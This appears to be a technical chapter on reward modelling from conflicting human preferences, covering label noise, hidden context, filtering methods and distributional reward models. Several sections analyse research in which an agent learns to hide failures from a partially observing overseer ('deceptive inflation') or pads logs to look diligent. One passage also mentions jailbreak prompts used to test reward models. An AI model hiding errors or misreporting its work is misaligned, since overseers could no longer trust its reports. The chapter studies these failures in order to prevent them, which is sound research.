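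Some models ignored context they were given. In one test, researchers told nine models to rate bad replies higher than good ones, so a model that obeyed would agree with people's original choices less than half of the time. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, seven of the nine still agreed with people more than half of the time. So if adding a feature doesn't improve a model's predictions, that is only weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant. A developer should first check that the model responds to the feature in cases where the feature obviously reverses the answer.

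The researchers also added context to 1,000 of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. When GPT-4 wrote the context from the prompt and the two replies, the better reward models' accuracy rose by only one or two points, from about 77% to 79%. When they also told GPT-4 which reply the user had chosen, the trained model's accuracy rose to 91%.

GPT-4 can invent a reason for a careless choice as easily as for a considered one, so missing context may not explain most of the choices that the reward model had failed to predict. If a user clicks on the wrong reply and it is shorter, GPT-4 can write that the user wanted something brief, and the reward model will then predict the mistaken choice. A fairer test would derive the context from some of a person's choices and use it to predict the others. Pitis and colleagues did this only for invented users, whose choices GPT-4 Turbo had made.

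### Annotators with search engines and language models

Raters may also lack facts about the replies themselves, such as whether a piece of code runs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI assembled 40 million comparisons to train reward models. Its annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The company then relabelled some of the comparisons in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

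| Method | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| People and language models | 87% | 77% |
| People and language models, with retrieval | 93% | 84% |

("Retrieval" means that the language models also saw similar comparisons that people had already labelled.)

These figures don't measure how often people agree with one another. The annotators made the original labels with the help of language models, which favors methods that also use them. They also discarded comparisons they couldn't decide, so the most ambiguous cases may be missing.

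Adding language models to human annotation raised agreement by 6 points on objective comparisons but only 1 point on subjective ones, which makes sense if the tools mainly supply missing facts. Retrieval raised both by a similar amount, 6 and 7 points. Labellers can learn the team's standards from past decisions, so some of this increase may come from pushing every label towards those standards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed guidelines may fail to capture minority preferences.

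A second experiment tested whether better-informed annotators produce a better reward model. The same people labelled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. The starting reward model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels made from the conversation and replies alone raised it to 71.4, and adding a description of what a good reply should do raised it to 72.1. The full procedure, with search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2.

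Before this labelling, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point benefit of the description could easily be chance. The further 2.1 points from the full procedure are more convincing. Some of that gain could still come from raters taking more care, since a person who has to look something up probably spends longer on the comparison.

### Changing what people believe about the world

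In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang changed people's beliefs while keeping their goal the same. In the experiment, 211 people, mostly students, helped plan a path for an elf who wants a cookie and must avoid the holes on the map. Each person saw either grassy or icy ground, then read a message saying that the ground was stable or that the elf could slip into a hole from a neighbouring tile. The elf never moved during the games, so nobody found out whether it would slip.

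A small calculation shows why the message should matter. The researchers computed the best paths using a penalty of 1 point per step, a penalty of 100 for falling into a hole, and a one-in-three chance of slipping on dangerous tiles. Suppose a shortcut crosses one such tile and the safe detour takes six extra steps. If the ground is slippery, the shortcut loses about 33 points on average, while the detour loses 6. The detour is better for anyone who thinks there is more than an 18% chance that the ground is slippery. If one person puts the chance at 10% and another at 30%, they will disagree about the path even though they want the same thing. Each will also give the same answer if asked again, so repeating the question could make their disagreement look like a difference in values.

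Participants gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two paths, corrected a path by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles, a version of an off-switch, that stopped the elf and made it plan a new route. On a combined measure, those who read the warning favoured paths that were about one standard deviation more cautious. There was no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, though a study of this size could miss a small one. Switching from comparisons to corrections is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

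The researchers also asked people how likely the elf was to slip. The change in this stated belief accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of the effect among people who saw grass and 0.33 among those who saw ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single question didn't capture, or people may have treated the messages as instructions. The warning began with "BE CAREFUL!" and the reassuring message with "Relax", which are both close to instructions.

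A learner that assumes everybody knows how the ground behaves would conclude that the cautious group likes long walks. Recording which message each person had read could help it predict their choices, but the message doesn't change the ground. If the ground is stable, the remedy is to correct the mistaken belief, because an elf that takes the detour whenever its overseer is worried will waste steps. Shaheen and colleagues mention earlier work by Dandekar and colleagues, who found that people's preferences also depend on what they believe the agent can do.

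### When the overseer sees less than the learner

Lang and colleagues provide a mathematical model of an overseer who has to guess what happened. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let B(s | o) be the probability that the overseer gives to s after seeing o. The overseer then judges what they saw by its apparent value:

apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over every s

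The overseer chooses between two sessions according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones.

In the full version of their installation example, the agent has to install two packages and can hide the error message if the second installation fails. An overseer who sees only that the first package installed can't tell whether the agent stopped there or tried the second and hid the failure. Suppose the overseer considers both cases equally likely.

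| What happened | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations succeeded | 11 | 11 |
| The agent stopped after the first | 1 | −2 |
| The second failed and the error was visible | −4 | −4 |
| The second failed and the agent hid the error | −5 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. A hidden failure appears 2 points better than a visible one, so the overseer prefers it 88% of the time, although it is 1 point worse.

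If the second installation succeeds half the time, trying it with errors visible is worth 3.5 points on average. Trying it with errors hidden is worth only 3 but appears to the overseer to be worth 4.5, so a learner trained on the overseer's feedback will hide errors. To prevent this, the overseer would have to be more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, the overseer dislikes long logs but doubts that a silent installation happened, so the agent learns to produce long logs to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and they call behaviour like hiding the error "deceptive inflation". They proved that if the same events always look the same to the overseer, and the policy that looks best is not the best one, then it has at least one of these faults.

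A learner that is given the overseer's beliefs can do better, because it can treat −2 as an average and not as the value of a hidden failure. But it still can't recover the two values that were averaged. Stopping could be worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, or the other way round, and the overseer would give the same feedback. In general, the feedback determines the true values up to a constant and any changes that cancel out in the overseer's beliefs. Lang and colleagues call these changes the *ambiguity*. In some problems no such changes are possible, and the learner can then find the best policy from the feedback.

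They tested this with a simulated overseer whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. In all four settings, ordinary training failed to find the best policy. Training that accounted for the overseer's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback there was still ambiguous. It failed in the installation example above, where the learner kept hiding errors.

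Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a belief as a list of the features that the overseer thinks are present, rather than as probabilities for every possible sequence of events, which real overseers don't assign. In one of their examples, a person reviews code and misses a security flaw. If the person never notices a flaw in any of the code, the feedback gives no information about how bad flaws are, and the learner could even reward them.

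One more example can fix this. Suppose the person gives 2 points to code that seems valid but has a flaw they missed, and −3 to equally valid code with a flaw they noticed. If the learner knows what the person noticed, it can infer that a flaw lowers the score by 5 points and change its own score for the first piece of code to −3. But if it assumes the person noticed both flaws, the two scores seem contradictory, and averaging them gives −0.5.

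More generally, Lang and Forré proved that the learner can recover the true values if it can construct the real features of every possible outcome by adding and subtracting the feature lists the overseer believed. Its model of the overseer can be imperfect if it is broad enough to represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but the paper is purely theoretical.

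### Why splitting the state can reward concealment

Suppose the agent's state records only that an installation failed. The overseer approved one of the 15 sessions with a visible error and 14 of the 15 with a hidden error. These counts match the earlier example of a recorded feature, so the Bayes factor for splitting the state on whether the error was visible is again about 83,000. The split would also predict new answers well, and the overseer would probably give the same answers if they saw the same screens again.

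By all of these tests, the learner has found a missing feature. The feature determines the overseer's answers, but only because it determines what the overseer can see. The split gives the learner a better estimate of apparent value. If the learner uses approval as its reward, it learns that failures are acceptable if they are hidden.

A developer can distinguish this case from the heavy doors by showing the overseer the full record. An overseer who refuses heavy doors will keep refusing them, but one who approved a hidden failure will probably change their mind after seeing the error, as the experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests.

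The developer should mainly review approvals, because successfully hidden failures get approved. If 5% of approvals would change on a full review, a random sample of 200 would estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points. Some answers might change just because people are more careful the second time, so a comparison group should review the original screens without the extra evidence.

When the full record changes an answer, the learner should replace the original approval with the new answer instead of averaging the two. Averaging would still give the agent part of the reward for hiding a failure.

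## Reward models that treat conflict as rater error

Most preference datasets contain no repeats, and developers usually can't go back and show the raters more evidence. When training a reward model on such data, they often assume that a certain share of the labels are mistakes and correct for it.

Suppose a careful rater would prefer reply A to reply B with probability s, and a mistake reverses the recorded answer with probability q. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the chance that the dataset records a preference for A as

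P(A recorded) = (1 − q)s + q(1 − s)

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent raters, but mostly when two replies are close in quality. Flips also affect clear cases, and distort them most. If careful raters prefer A 99% of the time, the difference in reward is 4.6. With 10% flips, the dataset records A only 89% of the time, and the inferred difference falls to 2.1. To undo this, we can solve the formula for s, where p is the recorded share:

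s = (p − q) / (1 − 2q)

This works if flips caused the conflict. Suppose instead that 70% of the doors are light, the delivery robot can't tell which, and its overseer compares "open the door" with "wait for help". The overseer never makes a mistake, so the true flip rate is zero, but the result still depends on the rate the developer assumes.

| Assumed flip rate | Inferred preference for opening | Difference in reward |
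|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.6 |
| 29% | 98% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 100% | No finite value |

At an assumed error rate of 30%, the corrected preference reaches 100% and no longer reflects the heavy doors. No finite difference in reward fits a preference of 100%, so training keeps increasing the difference until something else stops it. Above 30%, the formula gives a probability greater than one.

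A robot that always picks the action with the higher score would open every door even without the correction. But a cautious robot would estimate a 30% chance that opening is wrong, and ask. In the earlier example, acting without asking was the better choice only if this chance was below 2.5%. Correcting for an assumed flip rate of 29% lowers the estimate to 2.4%, so the cautious robot would open the door without asking.

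A developer could easily estimate a flip rate of 30%. Answers about two randomly chosen doors disagree 42% of the time, as they would with a 30% flip rate if the doors were all alike. Asking twice about the same door would give the true flip rate of zero, and the correction would then do no harm.

### Changing the loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, here the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the recorded label. Researchers developed several of the following corrections for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same formulas work for reward models.

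*Label smoothing* computes the loss for the recorded label and for the reversed label, then adds them with weights of 1 − q and q. When q is 10%, the best prediction for a pair that nothing contradicts is 90%. This caps the difference in reward at 2.2 and limits the damage from one mistaken click. In the door example, smoothing makes the model less confident, lowering the fitted preference for opening from 70% to 66%. A correction based on the flip formula has the opposite effect on confidence.

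One such correction puts the formula inside the model:

1. Score both replies and use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference into s.
2. Use the flip formula to turn s into the probability of the recorded label.
3. Adjust the scores to make the recorded labels more probable.

Another version leaves the model alone and subtracts what the flipped labels add to the loss on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

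corrected loss = [(1 − q) × loss(recorded label) − q × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2q)

At q = 0.5 the denominator is zero, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The book recommends setting q between 5% and 20% for real data. With enough data, both versions give the values in the table above, including the unlimited difference at 30%. Xu and colleagues show that the second version adds a constant push of q / (1 − 2q) towards every recorded label, however confident the model already is. As a result, if each pair has only one label and the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, differences can grow without limit even for ordinary pairs.

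*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses symmetric losses, which don't require the developer to know the noise rate q. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to the same constant. With such a loss, random flips shrink the gaps in loss between good and bad reward models without changing their order, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. But in the door example, the best model under a symmetric loss is the same as if every label had favoured opening, so the minority labels still have no effect on the result.

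### Filtering out implausible labels

Filters try to find the individual labels that are wrong. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. A typical one works like this:

1. Train eight reward models on the dataset, each from a different random starting point.
2. For every pair, subtract the score of the rejected reply from the score of the chosen one, and average over the eight models.
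3. Flag the pairs with the lowest results, between 10% and 40% of the data.
4. Remove the flagged pairs or reverse their labels.
5. Train the final model on what remains.

None of the eight models could distinguish heavy doors from light ones, so all of them would score opening higher. Dropping the lowest-scoring 30% of labels would remove exactly those for heavy doors. The remaining labels would all agree, so a developer inspecting the cleaned data would see no sign of a conflict.

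The most successful method in the comparison removes a pair if more than half of six public reward models score the rejected reply higher. Yeh and Li trained chatbots on the cleaned data and scored their replies with another reward model. The average score rose on all four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it rose from 6.3 to 8.5.

Reversing the same labels lowered the score there to 3.2. Removing only the pairs on which all six models rejected the label lowered it to 3.3. This is more surprising, because if the flagged labels were mostly mistakes, the unanimously rejected ones should have been the clearest mistakes. The scoring model may also have the same preferences as the six voting models, in which case a higher score partly measures agreement among reward models. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't count how many good labels a filter removes.

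The researchers read 50 of the flagged examples from one dataset. Many had poor prompts, such as a plain greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Reversing a label doesn't help when the prompt leaves out information the rater needs, and removing the example hides the omission.

An earlier audit reached a similar conclusion about HH-RLHF, a large dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified six sources of unreliable labels, only one of which was a clear mistake by the rater. When the auditors disagreed, they attributed 28% of cases to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. The audit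 doesn't show how common mistakes are overall, because the auditors would have agreed about clear mistakes, making them rare among the disputed cases.

### Is nearly half of a public dataset wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, filter the data throughout training instead of once beforehand. Optimal transport is a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match one collection of items to another. Here it matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions:

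1. Turn each prompt and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Have the current reward model predict a score for every reply.
3. Calculate the cost of matching each label to each prediction. The cost is high if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label contradicts the prediction.
4. Find the cheapest matching that uses only a fixed share of the data, and leave the rest unmatched.
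5. Train the reward model on the matches, then repeat from step 2.

Pan and colleagues prove that this method limits the error on the examples it keeps. The proof assumes that replies with similar meanings deserve similar scores, and a missing feature breaks this assumption. All closed doors look the same to the robot, so the refusals would be the hardest labels to fit, and a method set to keep 70% of the data would drop them all.

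To test the method, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and measured the model's error on unaltered test data. The method reduced the average squared error of ordinary training from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best rival method scored nearly as well, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Chatbots trained with the new reward model also gave safer answers on three benchmarks. These results are good evidence that the method removes random flips, but none of the labels were flipped because of an unseen fact, so the tests don't show what happens to labels that are unusual for a good reason.

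The method requires an estimate of how much data to leave out. Pan and colleagues get this estimate with Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained classifier's predictions make it implausible. They also use Cleanlab to estimate the noise in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged as noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
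| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures measure how often a classifier failed to predict the label, not how often raters were found to have made mistakes. A classifier that only guesses will contradict about half of the labels if they are evenly split, so we would expect a figure of about 48% if the classifier had learned almost nothing about SHP.

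The classifier probably did badly on HH-RLHF because it saw each reply without the one it was compared with. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, count 160,800 pairs in the dataset's training data. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples, exactly twice as many, so they probably labelled each reply "chosen" or "rejected" on its own. But a good reply can be rejected and a bad one chosen, depending on the other reply in the pair. If the classifier didn't see that other reply, it was missing a feature it needed, and many of the flagged labels could be correct.

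Oprea and Bâra's results also make it very unlikely that 39% of the labels are random mistakes. If they were, even a model that always picked the better reply would match only 61% of the labels. Their best model matched 72% using the text alone, and 83% when they added four features (the reply's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal). Random mistakes can therefore affect at most about 17% of the pairs. Raters could still make more mistakes, but only if the extra ones follow a pattern that a model can learn.

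The 11-point improvement also shows how much a filter's results depend on its model. A filter that flagged every label its model failed to predict would flag 28% of the pairs with the first model and 17% with the second, even though the raters' answers are the same.

To find out how many of the flagged labels are mistakes, a developer would have to ask the original raters to judge a sample of them again, with both replies visible.

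### When mistakes follow a pattern

The models described so far use the same flip rate for every pair, but people probably make more mistakes on long or confusing replies. Xu and colleagues let the flip rate depend on the length of the replies, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model scores them. They train this flip-rate model together with the chatbot. If the estimated flip rate for a pair is above 50%, training can push the chatbot towards the reply that the rater rejected.

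To test this, they flipped up to 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback according to such features, and gave their method only the lengths. With 40% flipped, a small model trained with ordinary DPO picked the better reply 52% of the time. The corrected loss with a fixed flip rate did worse, at 48%, while the new method reached 71%. With no added flips, the new method picked the better reply 73% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO. But the model trained with the new method didn't write better replies. Its replies beat the starting model's in 66.9% of comparisons, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

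The method can reverse labels this confidently only because it assumes that a pattern in the conflict is a pattern of mistakes. Suppose that when one reply is much longer, 30% of labels favour it. Perhaps everyone would prefer the long reply if they read it all, but 70% of raters don't finish it. Or perhaps nobody makes a mistake, and 70% want a reply short enough to read on a phone. The flip formula gives 30% in both cases, with s = 1 and q = 0.7 in the first and s = 0.3 and q = 0 in the second. Xu and colleagues prove that their method finds the right preferences if its model of the mistakes is accurate, and the right model of the mistakes if the preferences are accurate, but these results don't cover a learner that starts with neither.

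Repeated ratings don't reveal a mistake that people make every time, so the developer would have to make sure the raters read both replies, or ask them what use they had in mind.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how such mistakes affect methods designed for random ones. Their learners control simulated robots, such as a two-legged walker or an arm that uses a hammer. A scripted teacher compares pairs of short movement clips, and the learner works out a reward from the teacher's answers. The researchers made 10% to 40% of these answers wrong, in several ways.

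| Type of noise | Comparisons the teacher gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Uniform | A random selection |
| Similarity | Those between clips that are alike |
| Magnitude | Mostly those where the clips differ in a quantity such as the force on the joints |
| Uncertainty | Those where the reward model gives the clips nearly equal scores |
| Hybrid | Those that combine uncertainty with similarity or magnitude |
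| Adversarial | Those where the wrong answer best fits the reward model's prediction |

The learners used RIME, a leading method for learning from noisy preferences. RIME keeps answers that fit the reward model's predictions and reverses some that strongly contradict them. With 10% of answers wrong, the patterned types of noise led to lower rewards than uniform noise in 20 of 24 comparisons on three walking and running tasks. On the running task with 30% of answers wrong, the average reward was 473 with uniform noise and 182 with uncertainty noise.

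RIME can find scattered mistakes because most answers about similar clips are correct. If most answers about one kind of clip are wrong, the reward model learns the mistakes, and the correct answers look suspicious. A missing feature also makes correct answers look suspicious when they are in the minority.

Patterned noise is sometimes less harmful than random noise. Magnitude noise often did less damage than uniform noise, perhaps because RIME could learn where the mistakes were. In another test, a small vision-language model was the teacher for a pole-balancing task, and 46% of its answers were wrong. The learner still scored −201, while a learner trained with the same share of random mistakes scored −2,237. Most of the vision-language model's mistakes were about nearly identical images, where the answer hardly matters.

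Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that do nothing about noise. RIME came first in 6% of the settings on the running task, 37% on the two-legged walker and 44% on a four-legged one. They take this as evidence that doing nothing can be better, and on the running task it usually was. But if all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did somewhat better than that on the two walkers. On the two-legged walker it earned more reward than PEBBLE, one of the three simpler methods, in 21 of 32 settings. Each setting had only five runs, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

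### Cleaning labels that can be checked

Cleaning works well when a label has a right answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. The reward model in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judges each step of a solution to a maths problem. A common way to label a step without human help is to have a language model continue from it eight times and call the step correct if any continuation reaches the known answer. This can label a wrong step correct because the model repairs it later, or a correct step wrong because every continuation goes wrong afterwards.

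Xie and colleagues first have another language model look for continuations that repaired the step, and stop counting those as successes. They then train a reward model, replace any label that differs from its prediction by more than a set amount, and retrain, repeating this several times. On a benchmark for finding mistakes in solutions, the average F1 score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second.

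The second stage is the same kind of filter that would erase the heavy doors. It is much safer here because no fact about the user could make an invalid proof step valid. The researchers could also check the first stage's labels against human judgments of each step. The labels' F1 score rose with each of the seven models they tried for writing the continuations. The practical benefit was smaller. When the final reward model chose among eight answers to each problem, 75.9% of its choices were right, compared with 71.5% with the original labels and 75.8% from taking the most common answer.

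*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) replaces doubtful reference answers with the model's own most common answer, once that answer is stable and becoming more frequent. This improved average results on six maths benchmarks by 3.6% to 3.9%. Using the most common answer makes sense in maths, where correct attempts agree, but in the closed-doors example the most common answer is to open them.

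Preferences have no correct answers to check against, but a developer can sometimes ask a question that is easier to check. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five people judge generated videos. They agreed 55% of the time when comparing two videos, and 77% of the time when passing or failing a single video on a specific point, such as whether a body was deformed. Some of this gain comes from a higher rate of chance agreement, but a measure that corrects for chance also rose, from 0.35 to 0.49. Asking the more specific question leaves the developer with less conflict to explain, without discarding anyone's answer.

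## Reward models that treat conflict as hidden context

A developer can also keep the conflicting labels and attribute the conflict to something the reward model can't see. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what an ordinary reward model learns from such labels, then designed a reward model that estimates how much the unseen facts matter for each reply.

### How often an option wins, and by how much

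They wrote the value of an option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, such as the rater's income or the weight of a door. The rater always picks the option with the higher value, so all of the conflict comes from z. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average rate at which an option beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives the same order.

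The proof relies on the fact that training stops changing the scores once each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must end up in the same order as the actual win rates.

A win rate ignores the size of the wins. Suppose option A is better than B by 1 point in 60% of contexts and worse by 10 points in the other 40%. On average A is 3.4 points worse (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.4 points higher, and a chatbot trained on these scores will learn to choose A.

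In that example the majority preferred the worse option. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair.

| Option | Value | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | Always 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. B still comes first, because it beats C 90% of the time. (The counts include a comparison of each option with itself, which scores one half.)

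The two orders do agree when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, adding an independent random amount from the same distribution to each option's value. Otherwise, no algorithm can be sure of recovering the average from comparisons. Suppose A is always worth 0. Raters split evenly between A and B if B is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, which makes B better on average. They also split evenly if B is worth 1 half the time and −3 the other half, even though B is then worse on average.

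Ignoring how strongly people prefer one answer to another hurts the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. But it is sometimes useful, because it stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Say three raters rank A over B over C, while two rank B over A over C. If each rater compares every pair once, A wins 8 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7. If B's two supporters falsely claim to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 wins and B comes first. Their answers would be repeatable, so a test for noise would not catch them.

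*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to direct preference optimization (DPO) and showed that the ranking also depends on which replies the developer includes. In one example, there are two equally common types of user. One type values three replies at 6, 1 and 4 points, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second reply has the highest average, and DPO ranks it first when the third reply makes up 2% of the data. At 4%, DPO ranks the first reply above the second, even with unlimited data and unchanged preferences.

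In another example, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, which have the lowest average value.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is *distributional preference learning*. The simpler version works like this:

1. For each reply, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single score.
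2. To compare two replies, it treats their values as independent draws from two bell curves. The probability that A beats B is then Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the raters' choices more probable.

The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, so it can represent a reply that half of raters love and half hate. A bell curve would represent the same reply as having middling value.

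To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

An r² near 1 means that differences between replies explain nearly all of the variation in value. The paper attributes the remainder, 1 − r², to hidden context. A large variance for a single reply suggests that something unseen affects its value, and the paper recommends that developers read such replies.

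The first test of the method used invented options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, while the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The method predicted wide distributions of value only for the options that depended on the coin.

A developer can also use the distribution to make a chatbot cautious by ranking replies according to the low end of their predicted values. The researchers used the value that a reply has only a 1% chance of falling below, which for a bell curve is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but informative reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The harmful reply would win 69% of comparisons, so an ordinary reward model scores it higher. But its low end is −3.7, compared with −1.2 for the refusal, so the cautious ranking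 puts the refusal first.

This depends on assigning the variance to the right reply. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves the harmful reply's predicted win rate at 69%, but the cautious ranking then puts the harmful reply first. Comparisons between only these two replies can't show which assignment is right. They also can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them changes no prediction. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about a related model, in which choices reveal only the difference in reward divided by the amount of noise.

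Comparisons with other replies help. A developer would need at least four replies to a prompt, each compared with all the others, to have enough equations to work out their means and variances up to a common scale. Most preference datasets have only two replies per prompt, so the model has to rely on what it learned from similar prompts.

### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds of label has no direct information about which criterion the rater used. In the original data, the criterion could often be inferred from the prompt, because the prompts in the harmlessness part mostly ask for something harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. This made the test cleaner,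 but it also made the hidden context stronger than in the original human-labelled data.

They then took 187 pairs of chatbot replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. The "jailbreak rate" is how often a reward model scored the harmful reply higher. "Helpfulness accuracy" is how often it agreed with raters about which of two replies was more helpful.

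| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

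Both models that predict a distribution did worse than the ordinary model until the researchers ranked replies by the low end of each predicted distribution. The ten-value model then ranked the harmful reply higher in 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, and lost only two points of helpfulness accuracy. The mean-and-variance model ranked the harmful reply higher in 38 pairs, and its difference from the ordinary model could be chance.

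These jailbreaks and models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The researchers tested only how the reward models scored existing replies and didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

As expected, the r² statistic fell when the two kinds of labels were combined. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the ten-value model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since one model scored 0.53 with both kinds of labels and the other scored 0.53 with harmlessness labels alone, there is no fixed value below which a developer should suspect hidden context.

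### Noise lowers r² too

The experiment shows that r² falls when developers mix two kinds of label. The researchers didn't test whether random mistakes also lower it, so a fall in r² may not mean there is hidden context.

A small calculation suggests that the mean-and-variance model's r² can't distinguish careless clicks from differences in taste. Suppose half of all replies are good and half are bad, and raters pick the good one 99% of the time. The model then gives an r² of 0.73. If careless clicks reverse 20% of the labels, raters pick the good reply 79% of the time and r² drops to 0.25. If nobody clicks carelessly but 20% of raters have the opposite taste, both figures are the same.

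The two datasets have the same share of each answer, so the model learns the same predictions from both. The method therefore detects conflict but not its cause, and a developer would still need repeated ratings to tell rater noise from missing context.

The statistic is more useful for testing a suspected cause. If a developer adds the rater's question (helpfulness or harmlessness) to the model's input and r² rises again on new data, the question was part of the missing context.

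The cautious ranking doesn't distinguish noise from context either. If raters often skim long replies and judge them almost at random, the model may predict a large variance for long replies, and a cautious chatbot will avoid them for no good reason.

### Which disagreements models can recognise

Zhang and colleagues studied conflicts between real raters in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of replies, and they disagreed about which was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair, and they disagreed in 24%. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

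| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
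| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or invented facts in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks for Zhang and colleagues' view that most disagreement comes from taste rather than mistakes. Its categories are based on the text of the replies, so they can't capture careless clicks. Zhang and colleagues also sorted only disputed pairs, so we can't tell how often replies differ in length when raters agree. If they differ nearly as often, length may have little to do with the disagreement. The "errors" category comes closest to label noise, because one rater may have missed a mistake that another noticed.

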